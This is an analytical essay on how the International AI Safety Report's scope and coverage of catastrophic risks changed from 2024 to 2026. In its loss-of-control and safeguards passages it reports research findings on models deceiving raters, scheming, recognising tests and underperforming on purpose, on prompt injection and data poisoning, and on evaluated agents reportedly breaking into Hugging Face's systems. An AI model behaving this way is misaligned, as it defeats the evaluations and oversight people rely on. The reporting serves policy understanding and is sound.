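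Pouget and colleagues accepted the narrow scope and the focus on risks as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project, and the same design protects the report's coverage of catastrophic risks. The reliance on published sources, however, weakens that coverage. Companies hold much of the most current data on what their best models can do. If a developer had run a careful test of whether its model helped with laboratory work and kept the result private, the interim report's section on biology could not have reflected it. In his closing note, Bengio had already moved to fix part of this problem by inviting companies, which he had kept out of the interim report, and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition.

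### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues did not think one institution could fix all four limits, because the remedies conflict. Including more countries and covering more subjects would win political support but slow the work. At the time, the UN was negotiating a Global Digital Compact, whose drafts included a scientific panel on AI. Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN produce one report and scientists based elsewhere produce another.

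| | UN report | Independent report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A wide range of AI's risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI |
| Authors | Scientists together with governments | Independent scientists |
| Governments' role | Deep involvement, similar to the IPCC | Limited, such as endorsing the questions to be covered |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | At least once a year |
| Host | The UN | Possibly the OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes or the International Science Council |

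None of the possible hosts for the independent report met all the criteria. The OECD had the most relevant experience, but its members are mostly wealthy countries and do not include China. The safety institutes had technical staff but belonged to an even smaller group of friendly countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was independent and inclusive, but much of its funding is tied to individual projects.

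The main argument for separation is that covering more subjects and involving policymakers would dilute the report. A report for the whole world has to cover the benefits of AI and the fear of being left behind, since many governments care about those most, and each added subject gives governments more to disagree about. When policymakers help draft the report, political interests can weaken its findings. Pouget and colleagues thought this most likely where uncertainty is greatest, as when writers assign probabilities to future scenarios. Loss of control is a clear example of such uncertainty. They noted that critics had accused even the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

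They also doubted that the UN could avoid the problem by keeping governments out of the drafting. They argued that a purely scientific process at the UN might still dilute the content on risk, while giving up the political legitimacy that is the UN's main advantage. They acknowledged a precedent in the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments, much like the AI report's panel, review drafts but do not approve them. But they thought this worked partly because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids the economics of the technology.

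However, separation could also weaken the treatment of catastrophic risks. Once a specialist report exists, the UN's writers can easily justify leaving loss of control to it. Bengio and his co-writers had reasoned the same way about autonomous weapons, and Pouget and colleagues advised the UN to be mindful of topics that other international processes already cover. The report that governments had negotiated and endorsed might then contain almost nothing on catastrophe, while the full treatment reached mainly the governments that were already worried. A diluted chapter on loss of control would be better than none for a minister who reads only the UN report.

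Pouget and colleagues partly addressed this by proposing that the UN draw on the independent report without making it the only source for its own analysis of advanced AI, which assumes that the UN would still cover the subject. They also pointed to the Stern Review, a 2006 British-commissioned study of the economics of climate change, which influenced UN work without any formal link. But the UN had already been working on climate change for years, so the review had a ready audience. Separate reports would serve catastrophic risks best if the UN kept at least a short chapter on them in its own report, which the proposal didn't guarantee.

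They also conceded that if the world could sustain only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable. They were judging what governments would support, and by their own argument such a report would be more at risk of being watered down than the one Bengio was already writing.

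## The January 2025 report: one kind of AI and a long list of risks

In January 2025, eight months after the interim report, Bengio and his team published the first full edition. They limited it to general-purpose AI in almost the same words as before, and again covered thirteen kinds of harm.

### Thirteen risks again

The contents pages of the edition by Bengio and colleagues list these sections on risks:

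| Group | Sections |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI research divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright infringement |

Another section covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. The International AI Safety Report treats open release as a factor in many of the other risks.

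One change of name makes the danger easier to see. "Dual-use science" became "biological and chemical attacks", and the section now covered chemical weapons.

Restricting the report to general-purpose AI did not shorten its list of risks, because Bengio had no second rule about which harms to include. The catastrophic risks kept a similar share of the chapter, with about 26 of its 96 pages, compared with about six of 27 in the interim report.

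As in the interim report, the writers applied the restriction to general-purpose AI loosely. Their examples of bias include a hiring dataset and a recommendation system. In the section on biology, they counted AlphaFold2 as general-purpose because other researchers have adapted it to many tasks, although its makers designed it only to predict protein structures. They acknowledged that biologists and AI researchers disagree about where to draw this line, and a stricter reading would have excluded some of their evidence on weapons design.

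### Biological and chemical weapons

In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues found no strong evidence that the AI systems of the day made biological weapons easier to obtain. In January 2025 they reported growing evidence that AI was lowering some of the barriers, for novices as well as experts. Much of the new evidence came from OpenAI's own tests of one model, o1, which it released in September 2024.

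In those tests, evaluators rated o1's plans for producing known biological threats above plans written by people with a relevant PhD 72% of the time. o1's plans also contained details that the experts could not find online. Evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of PhD holders 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. On questions about releasing a biological weapon, o1 was accurate 80% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, which was four months older. OpenAI raised its assessment of o1's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

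A preference rating shows that a plan reads well to an expert, but it doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance. o1's instructions often left out safety information, such as a warning that a step would produce something explosive. The model also scored 100% on simulated mass production and 80% on simulated delivery, two stages at which state weapons programmes have failed. The details of those tests were not public, so it was unclear how realistic they were.

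Other evidence came from tools for designing molecules and predicting mutations:

- Researchers had taken software meant to make chemicals less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.
- A tool called EVEscape predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, while earlier models managed 17%. Vaccine makers could use such predictions, and so could someone who wanted a virus that evades immunity.
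- Some of the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned. The same study found that an update could catch about 97% of them.

The experts disagreed mainly about whether any of this helps a real attacker. Outsiders cannot settle that question, because governments classify much of the relevant research and treaties prohibit some of the experiments. The International AI Safety Report concluded that it was becoming harder to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future. This is much stronger than "no strong evidence", but it still means only that nobody could rule those risks out.

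According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help.

### Cyberattacks

The interim report had found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. By December 2024, the cutoff for evidence in the full edition, models had become much better at finding flaws in software. On tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities without help and GPT-4o detected 21%. Google's AI system Big Sleep found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in the widely used software SQLite, which led to a fix.

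Breaking into a live network is harder than reading source code. The attacker starts with little knowledge of the target and has to keep revising the plan, and a single wrong character can ruin an attempt. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the best score rose only from 10% to 17.5% between March and June 2024. Without guidance, models failed every exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. OpenAI rated o1 as low risk in cybersecurity, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no published system that had broken into a real network on its own. State-sponsored hackers were reportedly using AI for simpler tasks, such as translating technical papers and fixing errors in scripts.

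These scores may be too high or too low. A model may have seen the exercises and their solutions during training, which would inflate its score. But the tests usually count a near miss as a failure, even when a person with moderate skills could have finished the attack.

The report argued that AI would favour attackers only if it automated tasks needed for attack and not the matching defences, or if attackers had access to better systems than some defenders. A hospital with a small security budget and a patchwork of old equipment could be one such defender. Old software is a particular worry, because nobody has checked most of it with the new tools. When the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in 2014, some systems remained exposed for weeks after a fix was available, because administrators have to test changes before installing them, a delay attackers don't face.

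The January 2025 report's conclusion on cyber risks was also firmer than that of May 2024. It described large-scale risks in the near term as difficult to rule out, though it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Its statement that models still could not beat human experts soon became outdated. In 2025, an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams at a major cybersecurity competition, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

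### Loss of control

The evidence on loss of control had changed less, but some of the language became blunter. In the interim report, the writers had cautioned that the well-known statement on extinction from AI did not mention loss of control. In January 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign it, and that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The key points at the start of the section include human extinction as an outcome that some experts consider credible. If a committee had been softening the text, one would expect the language to have become milder.

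The section is also better organised than its predecessor. It separates "passive" loss of control, in which people hand decisions to systems they can no longer follow or no longer bother to check, from "active" loss of control, in which a system works against oversight. Most of the section concerns the active kind, which depends on whether future systems will have the necessary capabilities and whether they will use them.

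The International AI Safety Report listed ten capabilities that researchers have proposed could allow AI to undermine human control, including deception, the ability to copy itself and the ability to develop other AI systems. Nobody knows which combination would be enough for a loss of control. Tests of o1 had found rudimentary versions of some of these capabilities, and an outside organisation concluded that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means achieving goals by evading oversight. The report described overall progress since May 2024 as modest and noted broad agreement that existing systems could not pose a risk of loss of control.

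Somebody might deliberately tell an AI system to resist control. The International AI Safety Report noted that a founding figure of modern machine learning had argued that people should not resist being succeeded by AI. The more common worry is misalignment, in which a system uses its abilities in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. The report described two causes of misalignment.

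One problem is a faulty objective. In one study, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true. Some contained invented quotations that the raters believed. More capable systems may be better at exploiting raters' mistakes, but AI can also help people give better feedback, so the International AI Safety Report describes the evidence as mixed.

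The other cause is that a system can learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a simple system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old place. A more capable system might learn to behave well only while someone is watching. In early 2025 there was little evidence on how likely this was. By February 2026, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, some models could tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

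The International AI Safety Report kept the mathematical argument about agents that avoid deactivation, and illustrated it with a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once someone has switched it off. The report also kept the objection that the mathematical models make unrealistic assumptions, and noted that researchers cannot directly observe "goals" in a real general-purpose system.

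Experts disagreed as widely as before, but the International AI Safety Report clarified one part of the disagreement. It states that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will gain the necessary capabilities within several years, and it describes this as unlikely if progress is slower. A reader deciding whom to believe can therefore start with the forecasts of progress, for which there is at least some data.

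### The evidence dilemma

A minister who reads that experts disagree about loss of control may not know what to do with that information. The ban on recommendations makes this worse, since the writers cannot add that the minister should act anyway. In the 2025 edition, they addressed this by describing a choice they called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm arrives, or too late to prevent it.

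The dilemma is most severe when a risk grows suddenly. Bengio and colleagues gave the mild example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools could adapt afterwards, but a government could not adapt to an engineered epidemic that way.

Suppose, for illustration, that a harm would cost 100, has a 5% chance of occurring, and can be prevented with a measure that costs 1. A government that acts now pays 1. A government that waits pays nothing if the harm never comes, which is 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, it pays 1 if the evidence arrives in time and 100 if it does not. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 81%.

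But early measures may be badly designed, because nobody yet understands the problem. If acting now has only a 50% chance of working, while a measure based on later evidence would certainly work, early action has an expected loss of 3.5. Waiting then has a lower expected loss if the chance of a timely warning is above about 30%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to act now, because they estimate these chances differently.

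The report did not supply any of these figures, and nobody could have supplied them for loss of control. It gave ministers a reason to consider an unproven risk, since doing nothing could also cause harm. It also described ways to make the choice less stark. Governments and companies can set up early warning systems and decide in advance which evidence would trigger which measures, or require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The passage comes close to advice, but the report did not rank these options or recommend any of them.

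Readers can take the dilemma as a case for precaution or as an excuse for delay. In its section on loss of control, the January 2025 report leans slightly towards precaution. It warns that if progress is extremely rapid and deceptive behaviour is common, waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time to prepare. It then tells policymakers to consider what preparation would cost and the chance that the risk will never materialise. Bengio and colleagues kept the idea in the 2026 edition, whose stated aim is to help policymakers with the dilemma.

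Advances in AI overtook parts of the 2025 edition before it was published. OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writers had stopped collecting evidence on 5 December 2024. The model did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and reasoning, including one on which Bengio had thought such a result was out of reach. He added a signed note near the front, warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. Symbols beside several of the key findings refer readers to the note. As chair, Bengio had the final say and could add it within a few weeks, which would have been difficult if thirty governments had needed to approve each line.

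### Disagreement without named dissenters

No panel member is known to have recorded a dissent from the 2025 edition. Instead, the contributors collectively acknowledge that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies.

That sentence is honest but not very useful, because readers can't tell from it who disagrees about what. The sections on particular risks explain more of what the disputes are about, but they rarely attach a name or a number to a position.

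### Too narrow or too broad

The report's better-known critics say it is too narrow. Pouget and colleagues objected in a 2024 review that the interim report left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. The 2025 edition kept the same scope, so the objection still applied. If police arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition error, AI has harmed that person, but the report has no section that covers such harm.

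Bengio and colleagues repeated their 2024 reasons for covering only general-purpose AI, again referred readers to other forums, and told policymakers to bear in mind that other types of AI carry different risks. This division of labour is fair where another forum is addressing the subject, as with autonomous weapons. It is less helpful to a country that has no other source of advice on the AI it already uses.

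A week after publication, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised a different problem in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). He complained that the writers had listed risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how they had chosen and negotiated what went in. Ali Knott of Victoria University of Wellington also asked how the experts had decided what to include, on a seminar slide in *2025 AI Safety Report*, and answered with their own statement that they continue to disagree. Formally, the chair decides the scope. But the critics are right about the lack of explanation, and the February rules do not require him to give his reasons.

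Dobbe's main objection, which would apply even to a perfect list of risks, is that nobody can call a model safe without knowing where and how people will use it. He works in system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of software, people, rules and institutions. He uses facial recognition to show that a reliable system can be unsafe, since one that identifies faces perfectly can help someone to persecute a minority. Conversely, pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they are trained to respond when the weather changes. He also argues that simpler models would serve many safety-critical settings better than general-purpose AI.

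As Dobbe acknowledged, the report already mentioned system safety in its chapter on risk management, but he wanted it in the executive summary. His argument applies especially to passive loss of control, which results as much from trust, haste and competition between firms as from anything inside a model. The report noted that this kind had received especially little study, yet gave most of its section on loss of control to the active kind. Acting on his criticism could therefore produce a fuller account of one catastrophic risk without drawing attention away from such risks.

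No comparably prominent critic has made the opposite complaint about the 2025 edition, that its long list buries the gravest risks. The closest is the argument by Pouget and colleagues that covering more subjects would dilute a report, which they made about broader assessments in general. The complaint is still worth checking against the report. The writers arranged the sections by the source of the harm rather than by severity, so biological weapons come fourth, after fake content, manipulation and hacking. In the key findings at the front, the fifth point covers both large-scale effects on jobs and catastrophic risks, and it lists jobs first.

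Press coverage gives the complaint some support, since the long list made the gravest risks somewhat less prominent in two articles, though both still covered them. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* reposts a Guardian summary whose headline does not name loss of control. The text covers it third, after the environment, and explains why some experts fear extinction. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication for insurers, reported on weapons, jobs and loss of control in one short article.

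### Contributors and readers

The best defence of a long list is that it attracts people who would have ignored a short one. The contributors to the 2025 edition offer some support for this. Bengio and colleagues' senior advisers included Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund's research department. Nineteen civil society organisations and fourteen companies reviewed the text, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and Shutterstock, which sells stock images. Shutterstock would have had little apparent reason to review a report only on pathogens and rogue AI, while RAND, Anthropic and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would probably have taken part in either kind of report.

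The clearest case is Ireland, which dissented in 2024 and then had one of its own experts working on the project. Its nominee described that expert, the ethicist Susan Leavy, as a member of the core writing group, but the 2025 edition lists her as a senior adviser.

New contributors also shaped the report by bringing new material. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the outside reviewers for making it more comprehensive. A long list of risks attracts a broad group of reviewers, who then have reasons to ask for additions. The 2026 edition narrowed its focus to "emerging risks".

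The argument that breadth attracts more readers is weaker, because nobody has published figures on who read which chapters. A broad report is supposed to show readers risks they weren't looking for. An insurance executive who opened the Carrier Management article for the part on jobs, for example, would have come across loss of control a sentence later. It is unknown whether this changed what anyone thought about that risk. The limit to general-purpose AI also didn't mean much to some readers. Silicon Republic described the report as covering systems for tasks such as image and speech recognition, which makes the scope sound wide enough to include the facial recognition that critics said was missing.

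## The 2025 updates and the narrower list of risks in 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Bengio and his team published two short reports, the Key Updates. In the full edition of February 2026, they cut the list of risks from thirteen to eight, dropping only non-catastrophic risks.

### The First Key Update

The UK Government published the First Key Update in October 2025, less than nine months after the first full edition. Bengio wrote in the foreword that AI can change significantly within months or even weeks, which is too fast for a yearly report. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the launch announcement of 15 October, gave the same reason. Bengio had faced this problem in January 2025, when OpenAI's results for o3 led him to add a warning to an edition his team had just written.

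The update covers new capabilities and what they mean for a few risks. Developers had begun to reward models for solving hard problems, and the resulting "reasoning models" write out many intermediate steps before they answer. By August 2025, the best models correctly answered about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of thousands of expert-level questions, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024.

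Models had also become better at working alone. The update measures this by how long a person would need to do the programming and reasoning tasks that the best models complete half the time. That time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. The models did much worse at ordinary office work. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best agents finished 30% of 175 tasks.

The chapter on risks covers biological risk, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. Three of these five subjects are catastrophic risks, and by a rough word count they take up almost four-fifths of the text on the five, a larger share than in any full edition. The chapter was meant to cover only areas with substantial new evidence, so it could leave out copyright without suggesting that copyright no longer mattered.

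On biology, the update cites a study in which language models were better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The interim report had named troubleshooting as an ability that might change its assessment. But many of the new studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and experts still disagreed about whether AI would substantially help a realistic attacker.

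Three companies took precautions before that dispute was settled. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Neither company had shown that its models would help a novice make a biological weapon, but they could not rule it out. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it considered the model's technical knowledge an early warning sign. The companies faced the evidence dilemma that the 2025 edition had described for governments.

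The strongest result on cyberattacks came from a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, where one AI system found 77% of the synthetic vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code and patched 61% of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered it almost certain that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. In some cases, defenders already had only days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. AI systems were still bad at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance, so the main near-term threat was an attacker working with AI.

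On control, a small number of studies had found models that detected when they were being evaluated and produced misleading results, for example by performing below their ability. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, and nobody knew how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. The behaviour matters for every other risk because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that scores low on a test of biological knowledge may still have that knowledge.

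### The Second Key Update

The UK Government published the Second Key Update on 25 November 2025, the date given in PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The update covers safeguards and risk management and has no sections on particular risks.

Its findings on safeguards are mixed. Developers reported that their models had become slightly better at resisting "prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. With ten attempts, attackers still succeeded about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with a hundred attempts would almost always succeed. Real attempts are not independent, but a safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

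Other attacks target the training data. In one experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model misbehave in response to certain prompts. Researchers had tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but training them on fewer than a hundred examples could reverse this. Removing the dangerous material before training seemed to work better, although developers can hardly check every document in such large datasets.

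Every safeguard misses some attacks, so developers combine several, an approach called "defence-in-depth". If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But some researchers have designed attacks to break each layer in turn, and the calculation greatly underestimates how often such attacks succeed.

At least twelve companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a policy on how they will test and control their most capable models. That number had more than doubled in 2025. The frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously, so catastrophic risks are prominent in the update even though none of them has its own section. Few frameworks explain how much risk is acceptable, and many of their measures are voluntary.

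Like the full editions, the 2025 updates described these policies without making recommendations. They reported that companies had been inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary commitments, and worst at keeping those on protecting model weights from theft. The ban on recommendations did not exclude this finding, although it is close to an argument for regulation.

### The review of the updates

The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both Key Updates, and Bengio kept ultimate responsibility for them. The first update lists five individual experts who gave comments and the second lists three, but neither lists any companies or civil society groups as reviewers. The 2025 edition listed 33 such organisations.

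The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations that contributed from civil society and industry, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy. All four are also listed as reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the department may have been describing their work on the whole series. If the updates did go to fewer outside readers, that would help explain how the team published two within six weeks. It would also mean that fewer people could ask for another subject.

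### From thirteen risks to eight

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 edition on 3 February. They kept the restriction to general-purpose AI and added a second restriction, to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The table lists the edition's eight sections on risks, with the length of each section's nearest equivalent in the 2025 edition.

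| Section in 2026 | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 5 | 5 |
| Influence and manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical risks | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability challenges | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market impacts | 9 | 5 |
| Risks to human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| **Total** | **49** | **51** |

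The 2026 edition acknowledges in a footnote that its scope is narrower than that of the previous edition, which also covered subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Those four subjects took up 29 pages in 2025. The section on the environment was the longest on any risk at 11 pages, one page longer than the section on loss of control.

The 2026 report dropped two more sections that the footnote does not mention. One covered market concentration and single points of failure, where a fault in one widely used model could affect everyone who depends on it. The other covered the gap between countries in AI research and development. Together they filled nine pages in the 2025 report.

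Some of this material appears elsewhere in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues reported that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also noted that models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, which the 2025 edition might have treated as a form of bias. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw listed "concentration of power" among the challenges the 2026 edition reviews, though no section has that title.

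Bengio thinks the subject of power deserves more attention. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch, he worried that companies could use AI to create monopolies and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power. His report had just lost its section on market concentration, so it is unlikely that the new scope simply followed his personal concerns.

### The reasons for the change

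In his foreword, Bengio gave three reasons for the narrower list: the decision followed "extensive consultation", careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and the report should complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

He did not name the people he consulted or describe their advice. They may have agreed, or he may have heard conflicting advice and used his final say over the scope. Some earlier requests certainly favored a broader scope. Ireland's experts, for instance, had been particularly vocal about fundamental rights, and the section on bias was among those he dropped.

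The argument from uncertainty uses the evidence dilemma to justify the new scope. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a summary of the science should help most there. By that reasoning, the strong evidence of bias in AI systems is a reason not to give bias its own section.

They also appealed to the Bletchley Declaration, which supports either a broad or a narrow report. They quoted its statement that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and left its concerns about fairness, accountability and privacy for others to address.

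The UN panel made the division of labour easier to defend. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, and its seven areas of work include the environment and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Pouget and colleagues had proposed a similar pair of reports in 2024. But the UN panel did not publish its preliminary report until July 2026, so for five months a minister who wanted an assessment of privacy risks from either body had to use the 2025 edition.

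The new rule does not fully explain the eight sections. Sexual images made with AI do not require a frontier model, and the Second Key Update reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The harm is also well documented, so neither frontier capabilities nor thin evidence explains why the 2026 report covers it. The report dropped the environmental effects of AI, even though these depend partly on the huge data centres that companies build for their most advanced models. "Emerging risks" seems to be a loose description of what the team wanted to cover, and a different chair could have used it to justify another list.

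The writers changed along with the list. Emma Strubell, known for her research on the energy use of AI, and Deborah Raji, who has studied bias in facial recognition, wrote for the 2025 edition but not the next one. The newcomers include Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who have both written about how people might gradually lose influence to AI. The sceptic Sayash Kapoor stayed. The new scope may have determined who was needed, or the new team may have helped shape it.

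Although the list of risks was shorter, the number of civil society reviewers rose from 19 to 30, and the number of companies from 14 to 18. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation returned, but Shutterstock did not. Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the 2025 edition for its technical view of safety, is listed as an informal reviewer. This weakens the argument that the report needs a long list of risks to attract a broad group of contributors, though many may have joined because the report was by then well known.

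### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that general-purpose AI can provide pathogen details and laboratory instructions at an expert level. They also cited safeguards that developers had added as a precaution in 2025.

This is much firmer than the interim report's "no strong evidence", although the 2026 edition says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold attackers back.

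### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer, because criminals and groups linked to states were already using AI in their operations. Much of it came from security analyses by AI companies, which can see how customers use their models but have a commercial interest in how misuse of those models looks. Underground markets had begun to sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

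Bengio gave Transformer the example of an attack in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He argued that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The report itself left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

The executive summary also repeats the 77% figure from the First Key Update, but describes it differently. The October update said that the AI system had found 77% of "synthetic" (artificial) vulnerabilities, while the February summary said that an agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Both descriptions can be true if the organisers planted flaws in real programs. But readers of the later version could easily think the agent had found three-quarters of the flaws that programmers had introduced by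 accident, which would be a far more alarming result.

### Loss of control

As in 2024 and 2025, the main finding on loss of control was that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk. Bengio and colleagues added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The First Key Update's figure of two hours is longer because it counts tasks at which agents fail half the time.

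The 2026 edition says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The 2026 edition covers only evidence from before December 2025, so it could not include a breach that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats the breach as evidence of misaligned goals from a real system, whereas most earlier evidence had come from laboratories. The breach was not loss of control as the 2026 edition defines it, because people stopped the agents and the definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

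### Pages on catastrophic risks

The contents pages give a rough measure of how much space catastrophic risks received in each full edition and in the interim report.

| Edition | Pages on catastrophic risks | Pages on all risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 | 27 | About 22% |
| January 2025, with the section on open-weight models | 26 | 95 | 27% |
| January 2025, without that section | 26 | 87 | 30% |
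| February 2026 | 22 | 51 | 43% |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 leave out the opening page of each chapter. In 2026 the section on open-weight models moved to the chapter on risk management, so the fairest comparison is between 30% and 43%. The difference between 2024 and 2025 is less meaningful because a single page of the short interim report accounts for almost four percentage points, and its sections often began mid-page.

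Cyberattacks are the most doubtful member of the group, because many of them steal money or data without causing mass harm. If only biological and chemical weapons and loss of control count, the increase in the share is smaller but still clear, from 22% in 2025 (19 of 87 pages) to 29% in 2026 (15 of 51).

The catastrophic risks gained a larger share of the pages only because the other risks were cut from 61 pages to 29. The catastrophic risks themselves lost four pages between the two editions, two from biological and chemical weapons and two from loss of control. If the International AI Safety Report 2026 had dropped the six sections and changed nothing else, the catastrophic risks would have filled 26 of the remaining 49 pages, or 53%. Their actual share was ten points lower, at 43%, mainly because the new section on human autonomy took seven pages.

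That section covers "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without checking it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had treated a similar habit as part of passive loss of control, so some of the section's seven pages could count towards the catastrophic risks. Counting all seven would bring the share to 57%, but that would overstate it, because the section also covers loneliness among people who use companion apps.

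The page count misses material on catastrophic risks outside the chapter on risks. The forecasts of what AI may be able to do by 2030 matter for loss of control, and the chapter on risk management discusses safeguards against biological weapons. A page of firm warnings also counts the same as a page of doubts, and the editions differ in layout, so a page in 2026 may hold more or fewer words than one in 2025.

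The length of a section also doesn't determine what people read first. The 2026 edition opens with seven key developments since the previous one, including one on biological weapons, one on cyberattacks, and one on the growing difficulty of testing models before release. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report chose six highlights for its press release. One is about deepfakes, and none mentions loss of control by name. A journalist working from the release might not have noticed that loss of control had the longest section of any risk.

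### Growing evidence as an explanation

Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs that models deceive, cheat and recognise when people are testing them. If the evidence for catastrophic risks grew during 2025, the writers would have had good reason to give those risks more attention under any rules, and the report's design would deserve less credit for the change.

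This explanation doesn't fit the page counts well, because the sections on biological weapons and loss of control both became shorter even though new evidence had appeared on each. The writers also said that they chose their subjects because the science was uncertain. If they had selected risks for the strength of the evidence, bias would have had a stronger case for inclusion than loss of control.

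I think it is too harsh to call the shorter coverage of catastrophic risks a dilution, even though the evidence was growing. The pages on these risks fell by only 15%, while the whole report became about a third shorter. A shorter section can also be clearer, and the finding on biological weapons did not become milder.

Growing evidence explains the wording better than any rule about the panel or the chair. The statements about biology and cyberattacks became firmer between 2024 and 2026 as test results and reports of real attacks accumulated, and no such rule could have produced those results. The evidence on loss of control still came mostly from laboratories when the writers finished, and the central finding on it barely changed.

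Evidence may also have helped indirectly, by reducing the resistance Bengio met when he dropped the other subjects. In 2024, a government could have objected that a report focused on frontier risks was speculative. That objection was harder to make once three leading companies had strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse. Without records of the consultation, nobody outside the process can check whether this made a difference.

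The chair's authority explains the cuts more directly. Each of the six sections had readers who cared about it, and a government with the power to block changes might have defended the section it favoured. Thirty governments would probably have found it easier to keep all thirteen subjects than to agree on which to drop. Bengio could make the cuts without their approval, so the outcome also depended on his judgement.

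### Publications since February 2026

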